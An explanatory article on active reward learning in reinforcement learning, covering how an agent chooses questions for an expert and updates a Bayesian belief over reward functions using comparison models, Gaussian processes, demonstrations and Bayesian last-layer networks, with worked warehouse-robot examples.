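# Choosing which questions to ask an expert when learning a reward function: Bayesian reward inference and plausibly optimal policies

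## What is the agent trying to learn, and why are questions scarce?

Active reward learning is a family of methods in which a machine learns what to aim for by asking an expert. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that picks actions, such as a game player or a robot controller) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A designer ordinarily writes the reward function, which gives each state of the environment a number for how good it is, but for many tasks nobody can write it well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward function would have to work from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. An expert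 who can't write the reward function can usually still tell which of two attempts went better, so the agent asks the expert questions and reconstructs the reward function from the answers. Answering takes the expert's time, so the agent needs to choose its questions carefully.

### A decision process with the reward missing

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the present state and action), a distribution over starting states, a reward function $r$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In active reward learning, the agent is given everything except $r$, which only the expert knows.

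A policy $\pi$ is a rule that says how the agent acts in each state. Following it produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions; a clip is a continuous stretch of one. The return of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards it collects in expectation:

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t)\right]$$

This sum runs over time, but one can regroup it by state. Let $f_\pi(s)$ be the expected number of visits that policy $\pi$ makes to state $s$, with a visit at time $t$ counting only $\gamma^t$. These are the policy's visitation frequencies, and

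$$G(\pi) = \sum_s f_\pi(s)\, r(s)$$

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use matrix algebra to reach the same result, that the value of a fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards. The frequencies depend on the environment and the policy, so the agent can estimate them by running the policy without the expert, but it has to learn the rewards from the expert.

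For example, let $\gamma = 1/2$ and consider a warehouse robot that starts at a dock. From there it can drive to a workshop, where it stays for good, or to a loading bay, from which it always returns to the dock. There are two policies that never randomise, "stay" and "shuttle". Under "stay", the robot is at the dock once, with weight $1$, and in the workshop ever after, with total weight $1/2 + 1/4 + \dots = 1$. Under "shuttle", it is at the dock at even times, with total weight $1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + \dots = 4/3$, and at the bay at odd times, with total weight $2/3$.

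| State | True reward | Visits under "stay" | Visits under "shuttle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | −3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Workshop | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Loading bay | 9 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Return | | 1 | 2 |

"Shuttle" is the better policy here, and a robot that chose "stay" would have a regret of 1. A policy's regret is the best policy's return minus its own, both under the true reward function. Regret is the usual measure of performance in experiments, where the researchers know the true reward function and hide it from the agent.

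Now suppose the robot knows the first two rewards but thinks the loading bay's reward is equally likely to be 6 or 9. If it is 6, "shuttle" returns 0 and "stay" is better. Because return is linear in the rewards, a policy's expected return is its return under the average reward function. With 7.5 at the loading bay, both policies return 1, so the robot has no reason to prefer either. Whichever it picks will have a regret of 1 in one of the two cases. The robot could find out which policy is better by asking a single question about the loading bay.

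### The loop, and where it came from

Real problems need more than one question, and the agent asks them in rounds. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions before any answers arrive. It then scores a pool of candidate questions with an acquisition function, which measures how useful the answer to each would be, and asks the expert the question with the highest score. Each question it asks is called a query. The agent uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior based on the answer, and starts the next round from that posterior. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021), the agent stops after a fixed number of queries or when a convergence test is met. It then takes the mean of the posterior as its reward function and trains a policy on it with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

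The pool of possible questions can be enormous. With $N$ recorded trajectories, there are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs to compare (Zhou and Biyik, 2026, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*), so a thousand recordings yield 499,500 comparisons. An agent that can ask about only three hundred pairs will get answers for fewer than one in a thousand.

Researchers inferred distributions over reward functions before they used them to choose questions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from watching someone act, but Ramachandran and Amir pointed out in 2007 that behaviour seldom identifies a single one. They gave an example with four states in which at least three quite different reward functions explain the same behaviour. They therefore treated the expert's actions as evidence that updates a prior over reward functions, though their learner only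 watched and never asked questions. Learning from comparisons took shape in 2011 in two independent papers, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). In robotics, *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) synthesised pairs of driving trajectories for people to compare, choosing each pair to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. The same year, Christiano and colleagues replaced hand-designed features with a deep neural network and used comparisons of short video clips to teach agents Atari games and simulated robot movement. They chose the clips on which several copies of the reward model disagreed most, which they called a crude approximation, and found that on some tasks this did worse than choosing at random. Information Directed Reward Learning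 (IDRL), introduced by Lindner and colleagues in 2021, returned to an explicit posterior, but it chooses queries to learn about the difference in return between policies that may still be optimal.

### What one can ask

In the simplest kind of query, the agent asks the expert for the reward of a single state, as with the loading bay. It can also ask for a single number rating a whole clip of behaviour, or show the expert two clips and ask which is better. In a demonstration query, it asks the expert to perform the task. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) adds corrections and descriptions to the list.

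*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats most of these as the expert choosing, from a set of options, one that roughly maximises the reward. In a comparison, the set is the two options shown to the expert. In a demonstration, it is every trajectory the expert could have produced. The agent has to assume what that set contains, and a wrong assumption can lead it to infer the wrong reward. Where the reward is a weighted sum of known features, an error-free comparison rules out all the weights on one side of a plane through the space of possible weights. In the paper's example, a demonstration rules out more reward functions than a comparison does.

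Demonstrations often do worse despite this advantage, mainly because people find them hard to give. Sadigh and colleagues say that most people cannot properly demonstrate aggressive driving manoeuvres or how to move a robot arm with many joints. People also don't always want a system to behave as they do. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) cites driving research in which people preferred an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they themselves drove.

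A demonstration shows only that one trajectory is better than others from the same starting state, whereas a comparison can rank any two trajectories. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, because of this difference, the full set of comparisons leaves strictly less ambiguity about the reward than demonstrations do. The proof assumes comparisons across the entire space of trajectories, so it is of limited help to anyone who can ask only a few questions. It does not contradict Jeon and colleagues, whose example concerns a single answer of each kind.

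Christiano and colleagues found that people could compare clips consistently much more easily than they could score them consistently. On simulated robot tasks, training on comparisons also worked much better than training on scores, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so widely. On Atari, neither was consistently better. Longer clips provided more information per comparison but less per frame, and raters took a while to understand what was happening in very short ones. The team settled on clips of one to two seconds.

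### How much an answer can tell

The price of an easy question is a thin answer. Entropy is the standard measure of how uncertain a random quantity is, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, since one can mostly guess the result, and a coin with two heads has none. Information gain, also called mutual information, is the drop in the entropy of one quantity that one expects from observing another:

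$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - \mathbb{E}_Y\big[H(X \mid Y)\big] = H(Y) - \mathbb{E}_X\big[H(Y \mid X)\big]$$

Suppose a bag holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and the unknown $X$ is which coin it is, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty. The observation $Y$ is the result of one toss. Tails, with probability 1/4, shows that the coin is fair and leaves no uncertainty. Heads, with probability 3/4, raises the probability of the two-headed coin to 2/3 and leaves 0.92 bits. On average 0.69 bits remain, so the toss gives about 0.31 bits of information about $X$. The second form of the formula gives the same number by subtracting the part of the toss's entropy that is pure chance. The toss has an entropy of 0.81 bits, of which 0.5 on average would remain even if one knew the coin.

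In reward learning, $X$ is the reward function, or something that depends on it, and $Y$ is the expert's answer. A binary answer has an entropy of at most 1 bit, and the formula only subtracts from that, so no comparison can yield more than 1 bit, however detailed the two clips are. A comparison yields the full bit only if the agent thought both answers equally likely beforehand and the expert makes no mistakes. An agent therefore needs at least ten perfect comparisons to identify one of a thousand equally likely reward functions with certainty. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, so that one answer in twenty is wrong even on obvious pairs. This alone lowers the maximum to 0.71 bits. A rating on a five-point scale could in principle carry 2.3 bits, if people used the scale consistently.

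Information gain is one of several acquisition functions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview of the field, lists it alongside the posterior variance of the difference in reward between two options and the entropy of the predicted answer. The formula for information gain doesn't specify $X$, which could be the whole reward function or only the part that affects which policy is chosen. Much of the difference between methods lies in which $X they use.

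### What the setting takes for granted

Lindner and colleagues assume that expert answers are hard to get, that the agent can easily interact with the environment, and that its only goal is a good final policy for a single environment. Poor behaviour during learning therefore doesn't matter, and neither do errors in the reward model that don't make the final policy worse.

The time and money an answer takes depend a good deal on who gives it. Christiano and colleagues hired raters who took three to five seconds per comparison. Simulated robot tasks needed about 700 comparisons and Atari games 5,500, which took between half an hour and five hours of human time in all, with feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with the environment. The researchers estimated that five hours of labour at the US minimum wage would cost about 36 dollars, compared with 25 dollars of computing for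 a training run, and concluded that reducing labelling costs further was already bringing diminishing returns.

That objection is fair when any stranger can answer the questions in a few seconds, but it is much weaker when the answers must come from one particular person. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study someone teaching a robot to carry a knife or a mug of coffee around a kitchen. Because the person's attention is limited, their demonstrations convey only some of what matters, and a robot that asks for more demonstrations is relying on someone who has already struggled to give them. Such a person also can't answer questions in bulk. Bıyık and colleagues say that neural-network reward models usually need tens of thousands of comparisons, and Zhou and Biyik consider even thousands often impractical.

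The assumption that an agent can try out policies with little time or effort does not always hold. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) studies assistive devices such as exoskeletons, where the user has to wear the device while it runs a policy before anyone can measure the outcome or ask for a preference. The paper allows two minutes per query, so 200 queries take nearly seven hours in the device. In its simulations of users who are still learning to move with the device, users take that same amount of time to complete 95% of the adjustment.

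Lindner and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the restriction to one final policy. A reward model built from questions about one environment may contain little information about states that no good policy there would visit, and those states may matter in a different environment.

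## How does an expert's answer update a belief about the reward?

After each answer, the agent uses Bayes' rule to revise its probability distribution over reward functions:

$$P(r \mid D, q, y) \;\propto\; P(y \mid q, r)\; P(r \mid D)$$

Here $D$ is the record of earlier questions and answers, $q$ is the new query and $y$ is the expert's answer to it. $P(r \mid D)$ is this round's prior, the probability that the agent gave to the reward function $r$ before this answer. $P(y \mid q, r)$ is the likelihood, the probability that the expert would give this answer if $r$ were the true reward function. The agent multiplies the two for every $r$, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

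Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, calculate the posterior after many answers by multiplying the original prior by the likelihood of each answer. This is valid if the answers are independent given the reward function, meaning the expert considers each question afresh. The order of the answers then doesn't matter.

The prior matters most when the expert has given few answers, and any reward value it rules out stays ruled out however many answers follow. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) used a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves from cell to cell. The agent did not know the rewards of mud, water and lava cells, and its prior made every value between −100 and 0 equally likely for each. No evidence could therefore have led it to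 conclude that mud had a positive reward.

### Four models of the answer

To compute a likelihood, the agent needs a model of how the expert answers. The usual one for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 is a logistic function of the difference in return:

$$P(1 \succ 2 \mid r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_1 - G_2)/\tau}}$$

$G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns of the two trajectories under $r$, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how often the expert makes mistakes. At a very high temperature the expert chooses almost at random, and near zero the expert almost always picks the better option. Many papers use the inverse, $\beta = 1/\tau$, and call it the rationality coefficient. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) traces the model back to work on paired comparisons by Thurstone in 1927 and by Bradley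 and Terry in 1952. It also cites proofs that maximum likelihood estimation recovers the true parameters when the data follow the model.

Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, use the probit model instead, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$:

$$P(1 \succ 2 \mid r) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{G_1 - G_2}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

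This formula is right if the expert judges each return with an independent Gaussian error of standard deviation $\sigma$ and then picks the one that seems higher. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, make the simpler assumption that the expert picks the better path with the same probability however close the two are in value. Lindner and colleagues use a linear model, in which the chance of preferring trajectory 1 is $(1 + G_1 - G_2)/2$. This is a valid probability only if $G_1 - G_2$ stays between −1 and 1.

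The table gives the chance that the expert prefers the better trajectory under each model.

| Lead in return | Bradley-Terry, $\tau = 1$ | Probit, $\sigma = 1$ | Constant error of 10% | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.90 | undefined |

The choice of model matters most when two trajectories have nearly equal rewards or when the expert picks a much worse one. When the rewards differ by only 0.1, an agent with the Bradley-Terry model learns almost nothing from the answer, while an agent with the constant-error model gives it as much weight as any other. When they differ by 6, the Bradley-Terry expert picks the worse trajectory about once in 400 times and the probit expert about once in 90,000, so a single mistake can distort a probit posterior far more. With a constant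 error of 10%, no single answer can change the odds between two reward functions by more than a factor of 9. Wilde and colleagues' learner used the constant-error model and still performed well on simulated users whose error rate depended on how similar the options were.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) lets the expert answer "About Equal" instead of choosing a side, and adds a parameter for the smallest difference the expert can perceive. At the value used in the paper, the expert chooses "About Equal" 46% of the time when the returns are equal and 10% of the time when one is higher by 3. An "About Equal" answer therefore makes reward functions that give the two options similar returns more probable. Merker and colleagues modify the Bradley-Terry model differently, giving each feature of the behaviour its own rationality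 coefficient. A coefficient of zero means that the expert ignored that feature when answering.

### An update by hand

The warehouse robot believes the loading bay's reward is equally likely to be 9 or 6. Suppose it shows the expert two trajectories. In trajectory 1, it shuttles between the dock and the bay, and in trajectory 2, it drives to the workshop and stays there. If the bay is worth 9, trajectory 1 returns 2, which is 1 more than trajectory 2. If the bay is worth 6, trajectory 1 returns 0, which is 1 less than trajectory 2. The expert prefers trajectory 1, and the robot updates its belief using the Bradley-Terry model with a temperature of 1.

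| Bay's reward | Prior | Likelihood of the answer | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Posterior after a second such answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.366 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.134 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

For the second answer, the robot starts from 0.73 and 0.27 and multiplies them by the same likelihoods. This gives 0.534 and 0.072, and dividing by their sum gives 0.88 and 0.12.

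The arithmetic is easier in odds. Each answer for trajectory 1 multiplies the odds in favour of 9 by $e$, about 2.72, and each answer for trajectory 2 divides them by the same amount. The odds therefore depend only on the difference between the two counts of answers, and the robot needs a difference of five to be 99% sure. At a temperature of 0.5, each answer would change the odds by a factor of $e^2$, as much as two answers do here. If the rival hypothesis had been that the trajectories were equally good, the first answer would have raised the probability of 9 only to 0.59, because an expert who sees no difference still picks trajectory 1 half the time.

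### Linear rewards and samples

With two hypotheses, the posterior fits in a small table, but a real reward function can take infinitely many forms. Researchers commonly keep the problem manageable by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. In the driving simulator that Bıyık, Losey and colleagues use, the features are the car's speed, heading, distance from the centre of the lane and distance from other cars. The return of a trajectory $\xi$ is then $w \cdot \phi(\xi)$, where $\phi(\xi)$ is the sum of the features along the trajectory, so the agent only has to learn the few weights in $w$. Researchers often restrict $w$ to the unit ball, where its length is at most 1, and start with a uniform prior over that ball.

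The likelihood of a comparison depends on $w$ only through $w \cdot (\phi(\xi_1) - \phi(\xi_2))$. If two trajectories differ only in how close the car gets to other traffic, the answer is evidence only about the weight on that feature. If the expert never made errors, each answer would rule out all the weight vectors on one side of a plane. The Bradley-Terry model allows for errors, so an answer only makes those weight vectors less probable.

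The posterior is now the prior times a product of logistic curves, and no simple formula describes it. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, represent it by a set of samples instead. One standard way to draw them is the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm:

1. Start at some weight vector $w$.
2. Propose a nearby vector $w'$ by taking a small random step.
3. Compute the prior times the likelihoods of all answers at $w'$, and divide by the same product at $w$.
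4. If this ratio is 1 or more, move to $w'$. Otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio, or else stay and count $w$ again.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The algorithm doesn't have to compute the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1, because that total cancels in the ratio. After a run-in period, the share of steps the algorithm spends in any region approaches that region's posterior probability. The agent can then replace every average over the posterior with an average over the samples. To predict an answer, for example, it computes the Bradley-Terry probability for each sampled $w$ and takes the mean.

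Sampling works well here because Sadigh and colleagues use a log-concave distribution over the weights. Its logarithm curves downwards everywhere, so there are no separate peaks where a random walk could get stuck. The Bradley-Terry likelihood preserves this shape in the posterior. But the agent has to draw new samples as answers come in, and the method can only find reward functions that the features can express.

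### Gaussian processes and linear reward queries

Requiring the reward to be linear in its features can be a severe restriction. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues describe a robot playing a form of mini-golf with eight targets, each worth a different amount to the user. A linear reward would need something like eight features, the distance to each target. A non-linear reward can capture any ranking of the targets with two features, the speed and angle of the shot.

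A Gaussian process (GP) allows such non-linear functions. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. Lindner and colleagues use a GP to model the rewards of states, with a mean of zero before any answers arrive. The GP's kernel $k(s, s')$ gives the covariance between the rewards of two states, so an answer about one state also changes the estimate for states that resemble it. In their gridworld experiments, the kernel encodes which cells contain the same object.

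Lindner and colleagues define a linear reward query as a set of states $s_1, \dots, s_N$ with weights $c_1, \dots, c_N$, to which the expert responds with

$$y = \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j\, r(s_j) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_n^2)$$

Several ordinary kinds of question fit this form:

| Query | States | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of a state | that state | 1 |
| Rating of a clip | every state in the clip | all 1 |
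| Comparison of two states | both states | 1 and −1 |
| Comparison of two clips | every state in both clips | 1 for the first clip, −1 for the second |

They prove that if the belief is a GP before such a query, it is still a GP afterwards. The response is a sum of jointly Gaussian rewards plus Gaussian noise, so it is itself jointly Gaussian with the rewards of all other states. Conditioning one part of a joint Gaussian distribution on another always leaves a Gaussian. Write $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the mean and covariance of the rewards of the queried states, $\mu_*$ and $\Sigma_{**}$ for those of any states of interest, and $\Sigma_*$ for the covariance between the queried states (rows) and the states of interest (columns). The update is then

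$$\mu_*^{\text{new}} = \mu_* + \Sigma_*^\top c\; \frac{y - c^\top \mu}{c^\top \Sigma\, c + \sigma_n^2}$$

$$\Sigma_{**}^{\text{new}} = \Sigma_{**} - \frac{\Sigma_*^\top c\; c^\top \Sigma_*}{c^\top \Sigma\, c + \sigma_n^2}$$

The term $y - c^\top \mu$ is the surprise, meaning the response minus what the agent expected, and the denominator is the variance of the response. Suppose the reward of state A has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the expert rates it at 1 with a noise variance of 0.25. The mean for A rises to $1/1.25 = 0.8$, and its variance falls to 0.2. If the reward of state B has the same prior and a covariance of 0.5 with that of A, its mean rises to 0.4 and its variance falls to 0.8, even though the expert rated only A.

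The formula for the covariance doesn't include the response $y$, so the agent can compute how much uncertainty a question would remove before asking it. The agent also never has to draw samples.

### When the answer is only "this one"

For comparisons, this convenience depends on an approximation. A linear reward query assumes that the expert reports the size of the difference in reward, but a real expert only says which option is better. Lindner and colleagues code the two answers as 1 and −1 and assume the linear model from the table of answer models, with rewards between 0 and 1. The average answer then equals the true difference, so the binary answer is an unbiased but very noisy measurement of it. The noise takes only two values, and its variance shrinks as the difference grows. They replace it with Gaussian noise with fixed variance, on the grounds that the original noise is subgaussian,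 meaning that its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

The approximation gets the averages right, but it can behave oddly because a GP does not confine rewards to the range that the linear model needs. Suppose three states A, B and C have independent priors with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise variance is 0.5. The expert prefers A to B and then B to C. The update formula now gives A an estimated lead of 1.33 over C. If the expert next prefers A to C, the agent treats this as a measurement of 1, which is below its estimate, and lowers the lead to 1.14, even though the answer agrees with its belief that A is better than C. Under the Bradley-Terry or probit model, the same answer could only strengthen that belief.

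In their GP work, Bıyık and colleagues keep the binary answer as it is and approximate the posterior instead. The posterior is a Gaussian prior multiplied by a series of probit curves, so it is not Gaussian and has no exact formula. They use the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable reward values and fits a Gaussian there. Its covariance is $(K^{-1} + W)^{-1}$, where $K$ is the prior covariance and $W$ measures how sharply the log-likelihood of the answers curves at the peak. They mention expectation propagation as an alternative, which approximates the likelihood of each answer by a Gaussian and refines these one by one, but they chose the Laplace approximation because it is faster, though less accurate.

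Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues use a GP to assign a value to a whole trajectory, based on a few summary features such as average speed, while Lindner and colleagues use one to assign a value to each state. With rewards for single states, the agent can compute the return of any policy from how often the policy visits each state, even if it has never shown that policy to the expert. If the reward model were a neural network, the agent would need further approximations to maintain a posterior.

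### What the answers cannot determine

An expert's answers cannot reveal some differences between reward functions, however many questions the agent asks. The simplest example is a constant shift. Adding 10 to the reward of every state adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length, so it cannot change a comparison between them. In the GP update, if two states have independent priors with variance 1 and the agent compares them with a noise variance of 0.5, the variance of the difference between their rewards falls from 2 to 0.4, but the variance of the sum stays at 2. The posterior stays the same as the prior along any direction about which the answers give no information. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward at 0 for one arbitrary point.

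The shift is harmless for the warehouse robot, because it adds 20 to the return of every policy and so doesn't change their ranking. It would matter in a task that can end early, because a bonus for every step favors policies that take longer to finish.

If the reward may depend on the next state as well as the present one, constant shifts are a special case of potential shaping, which adds $\gamma h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)$ to the reward at each step, where $h$ is any function of the state. Over an infinite trajectory, this changes the discounted sum by only $-h(s_0)$, since all the other terms cancel. Two trajectories from the same starting state therefore keep the same difference in return. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that unlimited Bradley-Terry comparisons of full trajectories determine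 the reward only up to potential shaping where $h$ has the same value at every starting state, and up to arbitrary changes on transitions that the agent can never reach. Comparisons of fragments of any length determine the reward of every possible transition. This result allows the agent to compare a single step with an empty fragment, which amounts to asking whether the step is better than nothing.

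Comparisons can't separate the scale of the reward from the expert's temperature, because the Bradley-Terry formula contains only the ratio $(G_1 - G_2)/\tau$. Doubling every reward and the temperature gives the same answer probabilities, so an expert with strong preferences who judges carelessly looks the same as one with weak preferences who judges precisely. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues fix the temperature of comparisons at 1 and limit the length of $w$. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) fixes the scale by requiring the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, then infers the temperature together with the weights. Either convention works for choosing a policy, since multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best.

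If the temperature is known, the agent can use the expert's mistakes to infer how much better one option is than another. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free comparisons leave the reward more ambiguous than Bradley-Terry ones, because they reveal only the order of the options. Suppose the expert ranks three outcomes, with rewards of 0, 1 and an unknown $x$, and always picks $x$ over 1. The agent then cannot tell whether an even chance of 0 or $x$ is better than a certain 1, because that requires $x$ to be above 2. But if the expert picks $x$ over 1 in 73% of cases, the Bradley-Terry model at temperature 1 puts $x$ at 2. Skalse and colleagues note that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times. An expert with a constant error rate, for example, would pick $x$ equally often for any $x$ above 1. The extra information is therefore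 reliable only if the answer model is accurate, and people do depart from it.

Finally, many reward functions that would lead the expert to give different answers have the same optimal policy. With the dock at −3 and the workshop at 4, the warehouse robot should shuttle whenever the bay is worth more than 7.5, so learning whether it is worth 8 or 80 doesn't change the robot's policy. Wilde and colleagues drew 3,000 random weight vectors for a driving task. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the cost of the resulting paths clustered around a few values, because many different weights led to the same path. An agent that keeps asking until it knows the weights can therefore ask questions whose answers never affect what it does.

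### Demonstrations as evidence

A demonstration updates the same posterior as an answer does, once the agent has a likelihood for it. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume a Boltzmann-rational expert, who chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

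$Q^*(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. The expert acts at random when $\beta = 0$ and approaches optimal behaviour as $\beta$ grows. Like most related work, the method assumes $\beta$ is known. The likelihood of a demonstration is the product of the probabilities of the expert's actions over all its steps.

Suppose the warehouse robot watches the expert drive from the dock to the loading bay, with $\beta = 1$. If the bay is worth 9, $Q^*$ is 2 for this trip and 1 for driving to the workshop, so the expert chooses the trip with probability 0.73. If the bay is worth 6, $Q^*$ for the trip is 0.25, because an expert who acts optimally from then on would make it only once, and the probability falls to 0.32. Seeing one trip therefore raises the probability that the bay is worth 9 from 0.50 to 0.70, slightly less than one comparison did. But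 one demonstration can contain several trips, and after three the probability is 0.92.

A demonstration is uninformative when the expert's choice of actions makes no difference. For example, Bajgar and colleagues include a "jail" cell that the agent can never leave. All actions there are equally good under any reward function, so a demonstration that starts there leaves the posterior unchanged. The likelihood of a demonstration also takes more work to compute than that of a comparison, because the agent has to find the optimal values for each reward function it considers.

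Demonstrations also leave part of the reward undetermined. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the reward can depend on the next state, a Boltzmann-rational expert reveals at most the average reward over the possible next states. A reward function that fits the demonstrations perfectly can then assign any value in a new environment with different transition probabilities.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues use a simpler likelihood for linear rewards, proportional to $e^{\beta\, w \cdot \phi(\xi)}$ for the whole demonstrated trajectory $\xi$. They set $\beta$ to 0.02, so a unit of return counts a fiftieth as much as it does in a comparison. Their formula omits the normalizing sum over all trajectories the expert could have produced, which also depends on $w$. As a result, a demonstration increases the inferred weight of a feature that has the same positive value in every trajectory, even though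 it provides no evidence about that weight.

In simulations, this rough prior still saved many questions. The measure was alignment, the cosine of the angle between the sampled and the true weights, averaged over the samples. With one demonstration and ten comparisons, the learner reached an alignment that took 30 comparisons without demonstrations in the driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 with a simulated robot arm. More demonstrations didn't always help. Three did worse than one with the arm, which is hard to control, because poor demonstrations concentrated the prior around the wrong weights.

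The Boltzmann-rational model cannot represent a teacher who attends to some features and neglects others, so the agent mistakes neglect for a preference. Merker and colleagues try to correct the posterior before asking any questions. They draw Metropolis-Hastings samples from it, fit a Gaussian to them and sort the features into three groups, using the variation in the demonstrations and a language model's judgement of which features are relevant to the task. They keep the Gaussian's mean and covariance for features that the teacher demonstrated well, make the distribution flat for neglected features, and concentrate it near zero for irrelevant ones. In simulation, starting from this corrected prior beat standard active preference learning by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions.

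## Can the belief be kept when the reward model is a neural network?

An agent can keep only an approximation of the belief. A Gaussian posterior over a network's weights needs a covariance for every pair of weights, so its size grows with the square of the number of weights. Zhou and Biyik use a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units. With 17 inputs, such a network has 5,377 weights and a covariance matrix of 29 million entries. For a million weights, the matrix would have a trillion entries and take up about four terabytes. The exact posterior also isn't Gaussian. It can have many separate peaks, and a random-walk sampler takes far too long to explore them in so many dimensions.

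Storing only the variances, without the covariances, would solve the storage problem, but it would ignore the way a change in one weight can cancel a change in another. Duran-Martin, Kara and Murphy (2021), in *Efficient Online Bayesian Inference for Neural Bandits*, tried this on an image-recognition task and found that it worked very poorly. Staying with a Gaussian process (GP) is also difficult, because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of answers. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, used comparisons to optimise a test function with ten inputs. Their GP ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while their neural network processed all 4,000.

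### A Bayesian last layer

The cheapest approximation is to be uncertain about the last layer only. That layer is linear, so the predicted reward is $\theta \cdot f(s)$, where the earlier layers compute the features $f(s)$. This is the linear reward model again, with learned features in place of hand-made ones. The deep version of IDRL by Lindner and colleagues works as follows:

1. Train the whole network on the comparisons so far, using the Bradley-Terry likelihood and a penalty on large weights, which acts as a Gaussian prior.
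2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Treat the last layer as Bayesian logistic regression, with the trained weights $\hat\theta$ as the peak of the posterior.
4. Apply the Laplace approximation at that peak, which gives a Gaussian with mean $\hat\theta$ and the inverse curvature $H^{-1}$ as its covariance.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, writes out the curvature matrix:

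$$H = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the prior, $d_i$ is the difference between the summed features of the two clips in comparison $i$, and $p_i$ is the predicted chance that the expert prefers the first. Suppose there is one feature, with $\lambda = 1$ and $d = 1$. A comparison with $p = 0.5$ adds 0.25 to $H$ and cuts the variance from 1 to 0.80. A comparison with $p = 0.95$ cuts the variance only to 0.95. The expert's answer doesn't appear in the added term, so the agent can estimate the effect of a question before asking it, as it can with a GP.

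With 64 features, $H$ has only 4,096 entries. A Gaussian over $\theta$ also makes the return of every policyGaussian, so Lindner and colleagues can reuse their GP calculations, which is why they use one network where Christiano and colleagues used several. Cercola and colleagues apply the same approximation to about 512 weights on top of a frozen language model.

This approach can fail because the agent treats the features as certain. If the frozen layers give two states the same features, every possible $\theta$ gives them the same reward. The posterior variance of the difference in reward is then exactly zero, so the agent has no reason to ask about it, even if the expert would rate the two states very differently. Retraining the network after later answers can separate the states, but only if a question chosen for some other reason happens to reveal the difference.

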